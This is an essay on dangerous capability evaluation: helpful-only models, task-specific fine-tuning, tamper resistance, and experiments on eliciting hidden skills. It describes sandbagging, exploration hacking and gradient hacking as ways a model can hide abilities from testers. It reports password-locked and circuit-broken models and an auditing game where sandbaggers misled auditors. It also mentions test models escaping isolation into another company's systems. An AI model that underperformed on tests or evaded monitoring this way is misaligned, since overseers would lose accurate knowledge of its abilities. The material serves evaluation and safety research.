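# Fine-tuning and helpful-only models in dangerous capability testing: should they be required?

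## What fine-tuned and helpful-only testing is, and what a requirement would add

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. AI companies run them before releasing a model and often during its training. Government institutes and independent research groups also run their own. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to put around it, and how closely to guard the files that contain it.

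The results of a dangerous capability test depend heavily on which version of the model the testers use. Suppose a model scores zero on a set of questions about growing a dangerous virus. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused every question and had its refusals graded as wrong answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused. The difference matters because someone who strips out the safety training could get dangerous answers from a model that was only refusing, while a model that lacks the knowledge would stay harmless.

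The testers may also have failed to bring out a skill that the model has. Elicitation is the effort to bring out such skills, and it can involve better prompts, tools such as a web browser, extra computation or further training. Under-elicitation means scoring a model below the ability its users could get from it.

How hard testers should try depends on whose misuse they are worried about. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 guide for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, still leaves the user without centrifuges. So a test needs to specify an actor as well as a task, and the actor largely determines which version of the model is relevant. A novice uses the version on the company's website, while a state that has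 stolen the model can retrain it. Musheno also wants tests to measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow, rather than absolute risk, the total danger.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The model gains most of its factual knowledge, including hazardous knowledge, at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to answer questions or decline them.

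Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples of good responses and adjusts the weights so that the model produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not example answers, it can in principle give a model abilities that the testers could not demonstrate themselves.

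Safety training uses the same two methods to teach a model, among other things, to refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), of the research group FAR.AI, define refusal in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* as a response that gives the user no information. They point out that refusal need not come from the model's weights. A company can add a separate classifier that detects dangerous topics and blocks the reply, but anyone who runs the weights elsewhere runs them without that classifier. Some developers also remove hazardous material from the pre-training text, so the model may lack the skill, whether or not it would refuse.

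A user's options for getting around refusals depend on their access to the model. With a closed-weight model, the user sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, and the company can watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. Fine-tuning services fall in between. The customer uploads training examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them, which the customer can use without holding the weights. Companies typically screen the uploads, but Bowen and colleagues argue that determined customers can get past the screening. They also note that Google at the time did not restrict the data customers could use to fine-tune its Gemini 1.5 models.

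### Capability thresholds

A test score leads to action when it shows that a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a rule calls for stronger safeguards or no release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each field it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too.

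OpenAI explained in 2026 that a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The thresholds may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In that breach, models under test got out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems.

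The choice of version matters most when a model scores below a threshold, because the company's whole case for lighter safeguards then depends on the testers having tried hard enough to find dangerous capabilities. If ordinary testing already puts the model above the threshold, a more demanding test adds little.

### The versions a tester can choose from

The released model is the version that users receive, with its safety training in place. A helpful-only model complies with all requests because the developer left out the refusal training or reversed it. In task-specific fine-tuning, testers train a model on the dangerous skill, or on a close stand-in for it, before they measure the skill. OpenAI uses the term "malicious fine-tuning" when a developer imitates an attacker by both reversing the refusals and training the skill, in order to estimate the worst case.

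A developer can obtain a helpful-only model in several ways. It may have saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from partway through training, before refusal training began. Using this checkpoint takes the fewest resources, but the checkpoint lacks whatever the model later learned about reasoning, coding or using tools, so a low score may only reflect incomplete training. The developer can avoid this problem by repeating the later stages of training without the refusal examples, but that takes more compute.

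The remaining option is anti-refusal training, which starts from the finished model and trains it to comply. Once the weights are public, outsiders can do this too. They can also skip training and use a method from *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, another FAR.AI paper, that suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. Developers do not always make clear which method they used. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (2026) describes helpful-only snapshots as models with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed, which could mean either a separate training run or anti-refusal training.

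Older documents use different terms, which causes some confusion. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on a "pre-mitigation" and a "post-mitigation" version of each model. The pre-mitigation results would determine how much security the weights needed and how much safety work remained, and the post-mitigation results would determine whether the model could be released. But pre-mitigation testing was to include both base models and versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, so the term did not distinguish testing a model without refusals from testing one with additional training.

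The term "pre-mitigation" can also mislead because there is often no finished model from just before the safety work. Bowen and colleagues explain that developers may train for several aims at once, including refusal, in which case someone has to build a helpful-only model specially for the test. "Mitigation" is a broad word. OpenAI's 2023 list of mitigations included removing material from the training data, so a true pre-mitigation version of a model trained on filtered text would have to be pre-trained from scratch. "Helpful-only" is a narrower term, meaning only that the model does not refuse. OpenAI's 2025 framework moved in this direction by specifying a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, which "may require a separate model variant".

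### Three separate requirements

People who want stricter testing often ask for all of this together. There are really three proposals, and someone can consistently accept one and reject another:

1. The developer must run its dangerous capability tests on a helpful-only model that is otherwise as able as the released one.
2. The developer must apply task-specific fine-tuning before it measures a dangerous skill.
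3. The developer must measure tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a safeguard survives before the removed behaviour or skill returns. This applies above all to models whose weights it intends to publish.

Helpful-only testing is the least demanding requirement, because it measures ability that the model already has. Many dangerous capability tests are proxy tests, which use harmless or partial tasks in place of the dangerous one. If the questions look like ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, the released model may answer them all, so the requirement makes a difference only when the questions look dangerous. A rule would also have to define how rarely a model must refuse to qualify as helpful-only. Bowen and colleagues complain that companies have reported results for "low-refusal" models, or models "without guardrails", without clearly defining either term.

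A helpful-only score may exaggerate the danger of a well-guarded product, so Bowen and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the released model's results. Both are needed because a model that refuses reliably may or may not have dangerous abilities. If the helpful-only model shows no dangerous ability, weak refusals in the released model may be tolerable for now, though they are a warning about its successors. If it does show dangerous ability and the released model refuses reliably, the company might still offer the model through its own servers, but it should not release the weights, and it should offer fine-tuning only behind highly reliable safeguards.

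Task-specific fine-tuning is more contentious because it changes the model being tested, so the score also reflects the training data and the trainers' skill. A critic can object that the developer taught the model the dangerous skill that the test then finds. The reply is that an attacker could do the same, but this holds only if attackers will be able to train the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework accordingly matches the testing effort to the access attackers are expected to have, and gives fine-tuning as its example for models whose weights the company will release. A general requirement would need to specify how much computing power, data and expertise testers must use, or a developer could comply with a token effort.

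A tamper-resistance test produces a cost instead of a score: so many examples, or so many hours of computing, until the safeguard gives way. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* supplies a related measure. The safety gap is the difference between what an open-weight model's training leads it to refuse and what it can do once someone removes the safeguards. To put a number on ability in use, FAR.AI multiplies accuracy by compliance:

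effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose a model answers 60% of hazardous questions correctly when it tries, and complies with 5% of hazardous requests. Its effective capability is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% without changing accuracy, effective capability rises to 0.57. The difference of 0.54 is the part of the model's apparent safety that came from refusals. Tamper resistance is a separate measure of how much work it takes to get from 0.03 to 0.57.

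It is disputed whether developers should also measure tamper resistance. Bowen and colleagues hold that if a model without mitigations shows dangerous capabilities, publishing its weights is clearly unsafe. On that view, a developer should assume that the refusals will be removed, so measuring how long that takes adds nothing to the decision. Measuring tamper resistance makes more sense when the developer's case for release rests on a safeguard that is supposed to last. One example is a model trained without the hazardous text, where the test would measure how much training it takes to add the missing knowledge.

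### Which route to harm each requirement answers

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a released model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It gives the attacker access to abilities the model already has, without further training, so helpful-only testing is the natural way to measure what an attacker could gain. Testers can also try to jailbreak the released model themselves, but people keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a failure to find one today gives only a lower bound on the harm. Helpful-only testing also covers attackers who split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts.

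Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters and monitoring, so helpful-only testing is the minimum for assessing this threat. If the likely thief is a state with its own engineers and computers, task-specific fine-tuning is a more realistic test. But a helpful-only model is more useful to a thief than the released one. Bowen and colleagues consider the risk especially acute for organisations that keep unmitigated weights for research. A requirement to build helpful-only models would increase the number in storage.

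Customers of a fine-tuning service can attempt both anti-refusal training and task-specific fine-tuning, within whatever limits the company enforces. All three requirements are relevant, but the most informative test of tamper resistance would use the service itself, including its screening. A company can open such a service long after it first tested the model. OpenAI treats enabling fine-tuning, like releasing weights, as a change that can bring an existing model back under review.

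The case for all three is strongest when a model's weights are published. The attacker has unlimited time, nobody is monitoring use, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if the tests missed something. Methods also improve after release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives this as one reason to doubt that a developer can set a firm upper limit on what the whole research community will eventually get out of a published model.

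The last route is sandbagging, in which the model itself, without any attacker, strategically underperforms on a test. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a subject for research because it would undermine the tests that everything else depends on. Helpful-only testing does little about it, since a model can comply with every request and still give deliberately poor answers. Task-specific fine-tuning might help, because training that rewards good performance discourages holding back. This is a reason to fine-tune even a closed model that customers will never be able to retrain.

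## Theory: what each kind of test can and cannot prove

When a model fails a dangerous capability test, its developer learns that one team, with particular methods and limited time, could not get it to do the task. To release the model based on that result, the developer also needs to conclude that no likely attacker would do better and that the model will not turn out more capable in use than it looked in the test. In January 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set out the assumptions that lead from the narrow result to this broader conclusion.

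Strictly defined, a capability evaluation establishes an upper bound on some measure of the harm a model could do in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors (deliberately hidden weaknesses) it could insert into a company's code each month. The tester builds a proxy test, gets the best performance they can from the model, and extrapolates from that performance to the harm. Helpful-only models and fine-tuning improve only the second step, so they cannot make up for a proxy test that poorly represents the real task.

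### Bounding people and bounding the model

"Human-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerous a person could make the model by prompting it, giving it tools or retraining it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become by itself if real use triggers behaviour that the test did not. In both cases, the developer replaces the party it distrusts with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. Redwood Research calls this stand-in a bounding adversary.

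When the concern is people misusing the model, the reasoning is a fairly simple comparison of the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. A red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team fails to misuse the model, those terrorists would probably fail too.

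In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept this reasoning in principle but doubt that testers meet its condition. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are classified and so hard even to estimate. They also note that a state may have little reason to work on a model that can do only what its own experts already can, unless the model makes an attack much cheaper.

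More testers, or more skilled ones, help less when the model may be deliberately answering badly. A hundred contractors could prompt such a model for a year and learn little about what it can do. Redwood Research gives two arguments that a developer could use in this case, one for prompting a helpful-only model and one for task-specific fine-tuning.

### When prompting a helpful-only model is enough

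Prompting is the more convenient method, because one helpful-only model serves for tests in every field. It gives a sound bound if three things are true:

1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. The ones that remain are unlikely.

The list would include sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks that survives the helpful-only training, and imitation of people. For example, a model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity might write what a person would write in reply, without ever working out how to fool the detector. A developer may not think of everything that belongs on the list.

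Whether helpful-only training removes a behaviour depends on how widely it shows up. An aversion to harm probably appears across many requests, so including a small number of dangerous tasks in the training should remove it. Sandbagging could be much more selective. A model might hold back only on the few tests that matter most for its release, and the helpful-only training might never cover those.

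The developer then has to argue that selective sandbagging is unlikely. It could show that the model cannot come up with sandbagging strategies, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it passes easy questions and fails hard ones in the usual pattern. If a model deliberately underperforms on a few tasks, testers may notice the dip in its scores, and if it does so on many, the company's ordinary efforts to improve the model will probably train the behavior away. But testers can only notice a dip if they know what scores to expect, and nobody knows this for some skills, such as fooling a detector of the model's internal activity.

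In January 2025 Redwood Research judged that models were barely capable of this kind of deceptive reasoning, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. That judgement was about the models of the time, and a developer relying on it now would have to establish it again. Evan Hubinger is more pessimistic in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the essay behind much of this debate. Without fine-tuning, the model is never penalised for a wrong answer, so the test is trustworthy only if the tester has an independent reason to believe the model is not gaming it. Hubinger advises against entrenching such tests in regulation.

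### When task-specific fine-tuning is enough

For this method the developer splits its tasks into a training set and a test set, trains the model on one and measures it on the other. The premises are different:

1. If the model would underperform on the test set, it also underperforms on the training set.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance.
3. Training then removes the underperformance, including on the test set.

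When there are few tasks, training a model on some of them may not stop it from sandbagging on the rest. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. One of the test tasks is secret collusion with another AI system, and the model does badly at it. The model may lack the skill, or it may be sandbagging only on collusion, which no training example penalized. A random split protects against this only when there are many tasks of each kind.

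Developers sometimes make the training and test sets different to avoid teaching the skill they are about to measure. The model could then perform at its full ability in training and hold back in the test. Training on human demonstrations creates a less obvious difference, because in training the model continues text that a person wrote, while in the test it continues its own. A model that can tell these apart could imitate faithfully in training and underperform in the test. Redwood Research suggests mixing human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict whose words come next.

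The demonstrations may also be too weak. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, training on demonstrations brings out ability only up to the quality of the demonstrations or the model's capacity to imitate them, whichever is lower. If a model trained on grandmasters' chess moves still plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably never that good, but if it plays as well as one, it may have been able to play better all along. Similarly, training a model on the work of competent virologists could not rule out that it surpasses them.

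Human demonstrations can also teach a model methods that suit it badly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts, so copying the humans could make an agent worse. There is also no dependable way to manage without good demonstrations. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, and none performed reliably on all three of their challenges.

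Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can only reward successes that the model happens to achieve, and on a hard task there may be none. A model could also deliberately avoid succeeding, which researchers call exploration hacking. Suppose it learned of an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system during pre-training and never mentions it. Using reinforcement learning to train it to break into Linux machines would then not bring out that knowledge. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) shows that this is possible at least for models that researchers deliberately trained to do it, which resisted reinforcement learning in biosecurity and AI research tasks. Hubinger proposes training first on whatever demonstrations people can produce, even weak ones, so that the model makes some successful attempts for reinforcement learning to reward.

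Even when the signal is good, training may not remove the underperformance. If a model sandbags on one task in a thousand, its average loss hardly changes, but that task may be the dangerous one. A more speculative possibility is gradient hacking, in which the model interferes with its own training so that the updates fail to change it. Hubinger considers this the main threat to supervised fine-tuning on a random split, but doesn't expect models to be capable of it until they are well beyond human ability.

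Some indirect evidence supports that view. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* points out that engineers with full control over training have tried to build models that resist fine-tuning, and that a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid one leading method. A model has less control over its training than engineers do, so resisting should be harder for it. The argument covers only supervised fine-tuning, and better methods of tamper resistance would weaken it.

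Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures, such as having too few demonstrations. A developer can look for these failures by building models that underperform on purpose and checking whether training recovers the hidden skill. One example is a "password-locked" model, which shows a skill only when the prompt contains a password.

On balance, fine-tuning gives the better bound on capability when testers have plenty of tasks with known answers, but it adds much less for skills that people can neither demonstrate nor check.

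### Three scores and three decisions

It helps to have names for the scores. Let R be the released model's score on a dangerous capability test, H the helpful-only model's score on the same test, and F the score after task-specific fine-tuning of the helpful-only model. H − R is the refusal gap, the ability that safety training hides. F − H is the gain from training. Together they make up the whole difference between the product and the worst case:

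F − R = (H − R) + (F − H)

F will usually be the highest score and R the lowest, but not always. Clumsy anti-refusal training can damage a model, and fine-tuning on a small or badly chosen dataset can make it worse at the task. If F is lower than H, the fine-tuning has failed as elicitation, and the developer should not treat the low score as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

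In this example with invented numbers, a company has a proxy test scored from 0 to 100 and sets its capability threshold at 60. If a model scores 60 or more, the company holds the release until it has stronger safeguards. If the score is between 40 and 60, it offers the model only through its own servers. If the score is below 40, it publishes the weights.

| Version tested | Score (invented) | Decision under the policy |
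|---|---|---|
| Released model | R = 10 | Publish the weights |
| Helpful-only model | H = 50 | Offer it through the company's servers only |
| Model fine-tuned on the task | F = 70 | Hold the release until safeguards are stronger |

The refusal gap is 40 points and the gain from training is 20. The three scores lead to three different decisions about the same model, and the right decision depends on who has access to it. If the company hosts the model, offers no fine-tuning and keeps the weights secure, nobody outside the company can train it, so H is the better guide. If the company plans to publish the weights, R and H both understate what attackers could do, so F is the relevant score.

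Fine-tuning does not always change the decision. If F had been 55, the company would have hosted the model on either result, and the extra work would only have made it more confident.

### Whether the fine-tuned score is too high

The main reason to think F is too high is that the developer may have taught the model the skill instead of revealing it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that a higher score alone doesn't show which happened. They define a model's "accessible support" as everything it could practically produce before training, with limited attempts and computing. Training reveals a skill if it makes behaviour within that support more frequent, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach.

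A large gain can come entirely from revealing. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the idealised case, the best it can then do is reweight what the model already produces:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. In another invented example, a model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 22 to 1, so the model is now right roughly 96% of the time, although training only made it more likely to give answers it could already produce.

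Testers can therefore run an easy check before any training by sampling the helpful-only model many times and looking for rare successes. An attacker who can check answers quickly, for instance by running a piece of attack code, could use those successes without fine-tuning. In biology, checking may take weeks in a laboratory, so fine-tuning that makes a rare correct answer reliable increases the danger even if it creates no new skill.

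Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to put a number on the difference. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example, which measures how badly it predicted the answer. They subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh test questions, and add up the differences:

excess description length = Σ (loss before training on each example − final test loss)

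The result, in bits, is the amount of generally useful information that the model took from the data.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2 after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.2 after five examples, so it absorbed 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The other improves steadily, with a loss that averages 0.9 bits above its final level, so it absorbed about 900 bits. Tests before and after training would give the same results for both models, even though the first needed only a hint about what to do and the second had to learn the task.

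Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that in many cases a single example is enough to recover much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how few of a model's parameters have to be trained to reveal a skill. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

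These results come from tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, not from dangerous skills. Donoway and colleagues also limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning and warn that the number depends on the training method. Learning the required answer format can also distort the number. It is still a research tool, and regulators could not yet base a rule on it.

The distinction matters little if attackers could teach the skill as easily as the developer did. The objection to F is stronger when teaching the skill requires scarce data. An attacker who has that data could probably use it to train another open-weight model, so releasing this one may add little risk even if F is high. Training comparable existing models on the same data would test this.

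F can also be too high because fine-tuning has taught the model things that raise its score but are useless in a laboratory, such as the format of the questions or the habits of the people who wrote them. The usual remedy is to test the model on held-out tasks that differ from the training tasks, but the earlier argument about sandbagging holds only if the two sets are alike. A developer worried about both problems could keep two test sets, one drawn from the same pool as the training tasks and one from elsewhere. A high score on the first and a low score on the second would suggest that the model had overfitted to the training tasks, though selective sandbagging could produce the same pattern.

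The remaining objection is that the assumed attacker has too many resources. A company with its own supercomputers and staff biologists can train a model in ways that no terrorist group could. The developer should therefore match the attacker's likely resources and publish the budget it assumed, along with R, H and F. For example, when Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on biology and hacking tasks, their worst case was only as severe as the attacker they assumed could make it. If all three scores are published, a reader who finds the assumed attacker implausible can rely on H instead.

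### Whether it is too low

Barnett and Thiergart make the opposite objection, that tests can prove a model has a skill but not that it lacks one, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is complete. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws in one test. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A fine-tuned model tested with poor tools could fall short by a similar amount, so F is a worst case only relative to the tools, data and time used.

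Developers may have little time for fine-tuning tests before a release. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss before release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had ruled out in advance any that it could not carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. That limit is reasonable for a company with a release date, but an attacker with the published weights can take longer.

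The shortfall may have become smaller. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that it has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use so much reinforcement learning that they bring out most of the easily reached skills before anyone tests the model. If so, F − H should be small on tasks like those in the developer's training. The commenter allows that messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check, may be an exception. Many steps in building a weapon are tasks of this kind.

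The practical response is to use a safety margin. A participant in the discussion *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* concedes that strict guarantees can't be achieved but thinks probabilistic ones can. The developer estimates a range for the model's ability and acts as soon as the upper end, say the 95% limit, crosses the threshold. Part of that range comes from sampling error. On a test of 100 independent questions, a score of 55 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true score could be above a threshold of 60.

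The larger part is the chance that someone will find a better method, which can't be calculated from a formula. Past jumps, such as the one from Project Naptime, give a rough idea of its size and suggest that a margin of a few points would be far too small. Barnett and Thiergart are right that this falls short of proof. But for misuse, as they also say, testers need to bound only what people can get out of a model, and F estimates that better than H wherever attackers can train the model.

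### Why published weights weaken any fixed bound

All of these bounds assume that the deployment doesn't change, but the highest score anyone can reach with a given set of weights tends to rise as methods improve. A company that hosts its model can repeat the tests, so each bound has to hold only until the next test. If the score gets too close to the threshold, the company can tighten safeguards or withdraw the model.

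Suppose the company's model scored F = 52 at release and new methods then added 5 points every six months (both numbers are invented). The model would cross the threshold of 60 in under ten months. A company testing every six months would measure 57 at the first retest, see that the model would pass 60 before the second, and act in time. If it had published the weights, it would have the same information but couldn't act on it, so its bound at release would have to cover every improvement anyone will make for as long as people use the model.

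Publishing a model's weights also puts attackers on essentially the same footing as the testers. Barnett and Thiergart note that a developer can outdo attackers partly because only the developer has a version without safety training and can fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, so even a company that never publishes its weights relies on its security for the bound to hold.

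Redwood Research argues that lone attackers mostly depend on published methods, which a red team can also read. The team can therefore keep up with these attackers at any given time, but it cannot test today with methods that appear in two years. The developer of an open-weight model has to forecast those methods and leave a larger safety margin for them. The size of that margin depends partly on what other models will be able to do by then, because an old model's marginal risk shrinks as newer models overtake it.

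## Controlled experiments on whether these methods measure ability faithfully

Testers normally can't check whether their elicitation worked, because nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability. Researchers therefore hide a skill in a model and measure how much of it each method recovers.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the usual way of doing this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on two kinds of example:

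- problem → a weak model's answer
- password + problem + password → a strong model's answer

Without the password, the resulting model imitates the weak one. The researchers inserted a wrong password in most of the weak examples so that only the correct password would unlock the skill.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak model usually had about 1 billion. The hidden skills were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to get each skill back without the password. Success can be expressed as a share of what the lock had hidden:

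share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 74% after fine-tuning (invented numbers), fine-tuning has recovered 54 of the 60 percentage points that were hidden, or 90%.

On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King repeated the fine-tuning on eleven locked multiple-choice models. Average recovery ranged from 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means that the trained model slightly outscored the same model with its password.

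Unlocking one skill usually unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on other domains. The models recovered fully across branches and difficulty levels of mathematics, and recovery also carried over between mathematics and coding. On multiple-choice questions, recovery varied by subject. The pattern mostly held even when each domain had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with.

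Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

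Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for skills that testers can mark but not demonstrate. In the simplest version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining faults in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never reached a right answer, so there was little to reward. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations helped, as expected from Hubinger's proposal to start with weak demonstrations.

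Those models were only imitating a weaker one. The researchers behind *Exploration Hacking* trained Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open-weight model, to follow specific strategies for avoiding success, and some of these held up much better. The reason lies in how the training works. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and the trainer reinforces the ones that score above the group's average:

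advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group average) ÷ spread of rewards in the group

A model learns nothing if every attempt earns the same reward. On multiple-choice biology questions, one model picked wrong answers more or less at random, and because its choices varied, its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%. A second model, whose rule was to choose the shortest option, showed no improvement, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first model.

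A more elaborate experiment simulated the set-up that Wallace and colleagues used for gpt-oss, in which the model answers biology questions using a search tool. The model deliberately underperformed only when a tag marked the question as part of a test. It then searched for something vague, such as "biology studies", when it needed the name of a virus. Reinforcement learning taught it to search more often and improved its answers to untagged questions, but its answers to tagged questions got worse.

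Training on demonstrations quickly undid this. After ten steps of supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on tagged questions rose from 80% to 98%, matching a model that had never held back. A coding model that had resisted reinforcement learning stopped holding back after about 100 steps of training on answers that a smaller model had written and the researchers had filtered for quality. So the demonstrations don't need to come from an expert, as long as someone can pick out the good ones.

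A flat reinforcement learning curve is poor evidence that a model lacks a skill, unless the testers also tried training it on demonstrations. Testers can make it harder for a model to resist training by giving partial credit. On coding tasks with many separate checks, different attempts passed different checks, which gave the scores the variation that training needs.

### Prompting, internal edits and fine-tuning compared

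In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared these methods on models with hidden skills in coding and in answering multiple-choice questions. According to Le and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skills, but only fine-tuning worked on code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

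Le and colleagues accept the verdict on fine-tuning but dispute the one on steering. They found that a password lock works like a switch with a threshold. In one small model, the internal activity along the relevant direction sat at −28 when the model was locked and at +68 when it was unlocked. The skill came back abruptly at around +31, so a push that stops short of that point achieves almost nothing. Their method, reference-grafting, removes the current value and writes in the one that the model has when it answers honestly:

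new activity = old activity − (old activity · v) v + t v

Here v is the direction that separates honest from locked answers, and t is the honest value. The method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in the eleven multiple-choice models. In three cases using models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) similarly reports that an edit at a single layer restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs.

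These edits put no information about any particular question into the model, so they can't have taught it the answers. When an edit and fine-tuning give the same score, as they did here, the fine-tuning probably revealed a skill the model already had.

The tester, however, needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, and they must involve the same way of hiding the skill. Le and colleagues found the direction using school science questions and used it to recover hidden ability in hazardous biology. But a direction taken from a model prompted to underperform recovered roughly none of the hidden ability in a model fine-tuned to hide it. If a model decided for itself to underperform, testers might have no honest examples to use.

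Fine-tuning also failed in one case. Circuit-breaking is a safety technique that trains a model to scramble its own internal activity in chosen circumstances. When Le and colleagues added it to a password lock, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability, and grafting left the model slightly worse than before. The model still had the ability, since it scored within 4 points of its ceiling when given the password.

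They also tested a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and the result shows that a multiple-choice test can mislead. After grafting, the model chose the right letter often enough to suggest 89% recovery, but much of its writing was incoherent. Recovery was 35% when only coherent answers were counted. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs usable instructions, so the lower figure is the better guide to danger.

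### A test with blinded auditors

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they were given a password, and a blue team had to identify which models were underperforming.

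One of the two, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on almost everything. The other, Oak, held back only on hacking exercises, and its password was the indentation of the text that described its tools. The blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. They concluded that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy.

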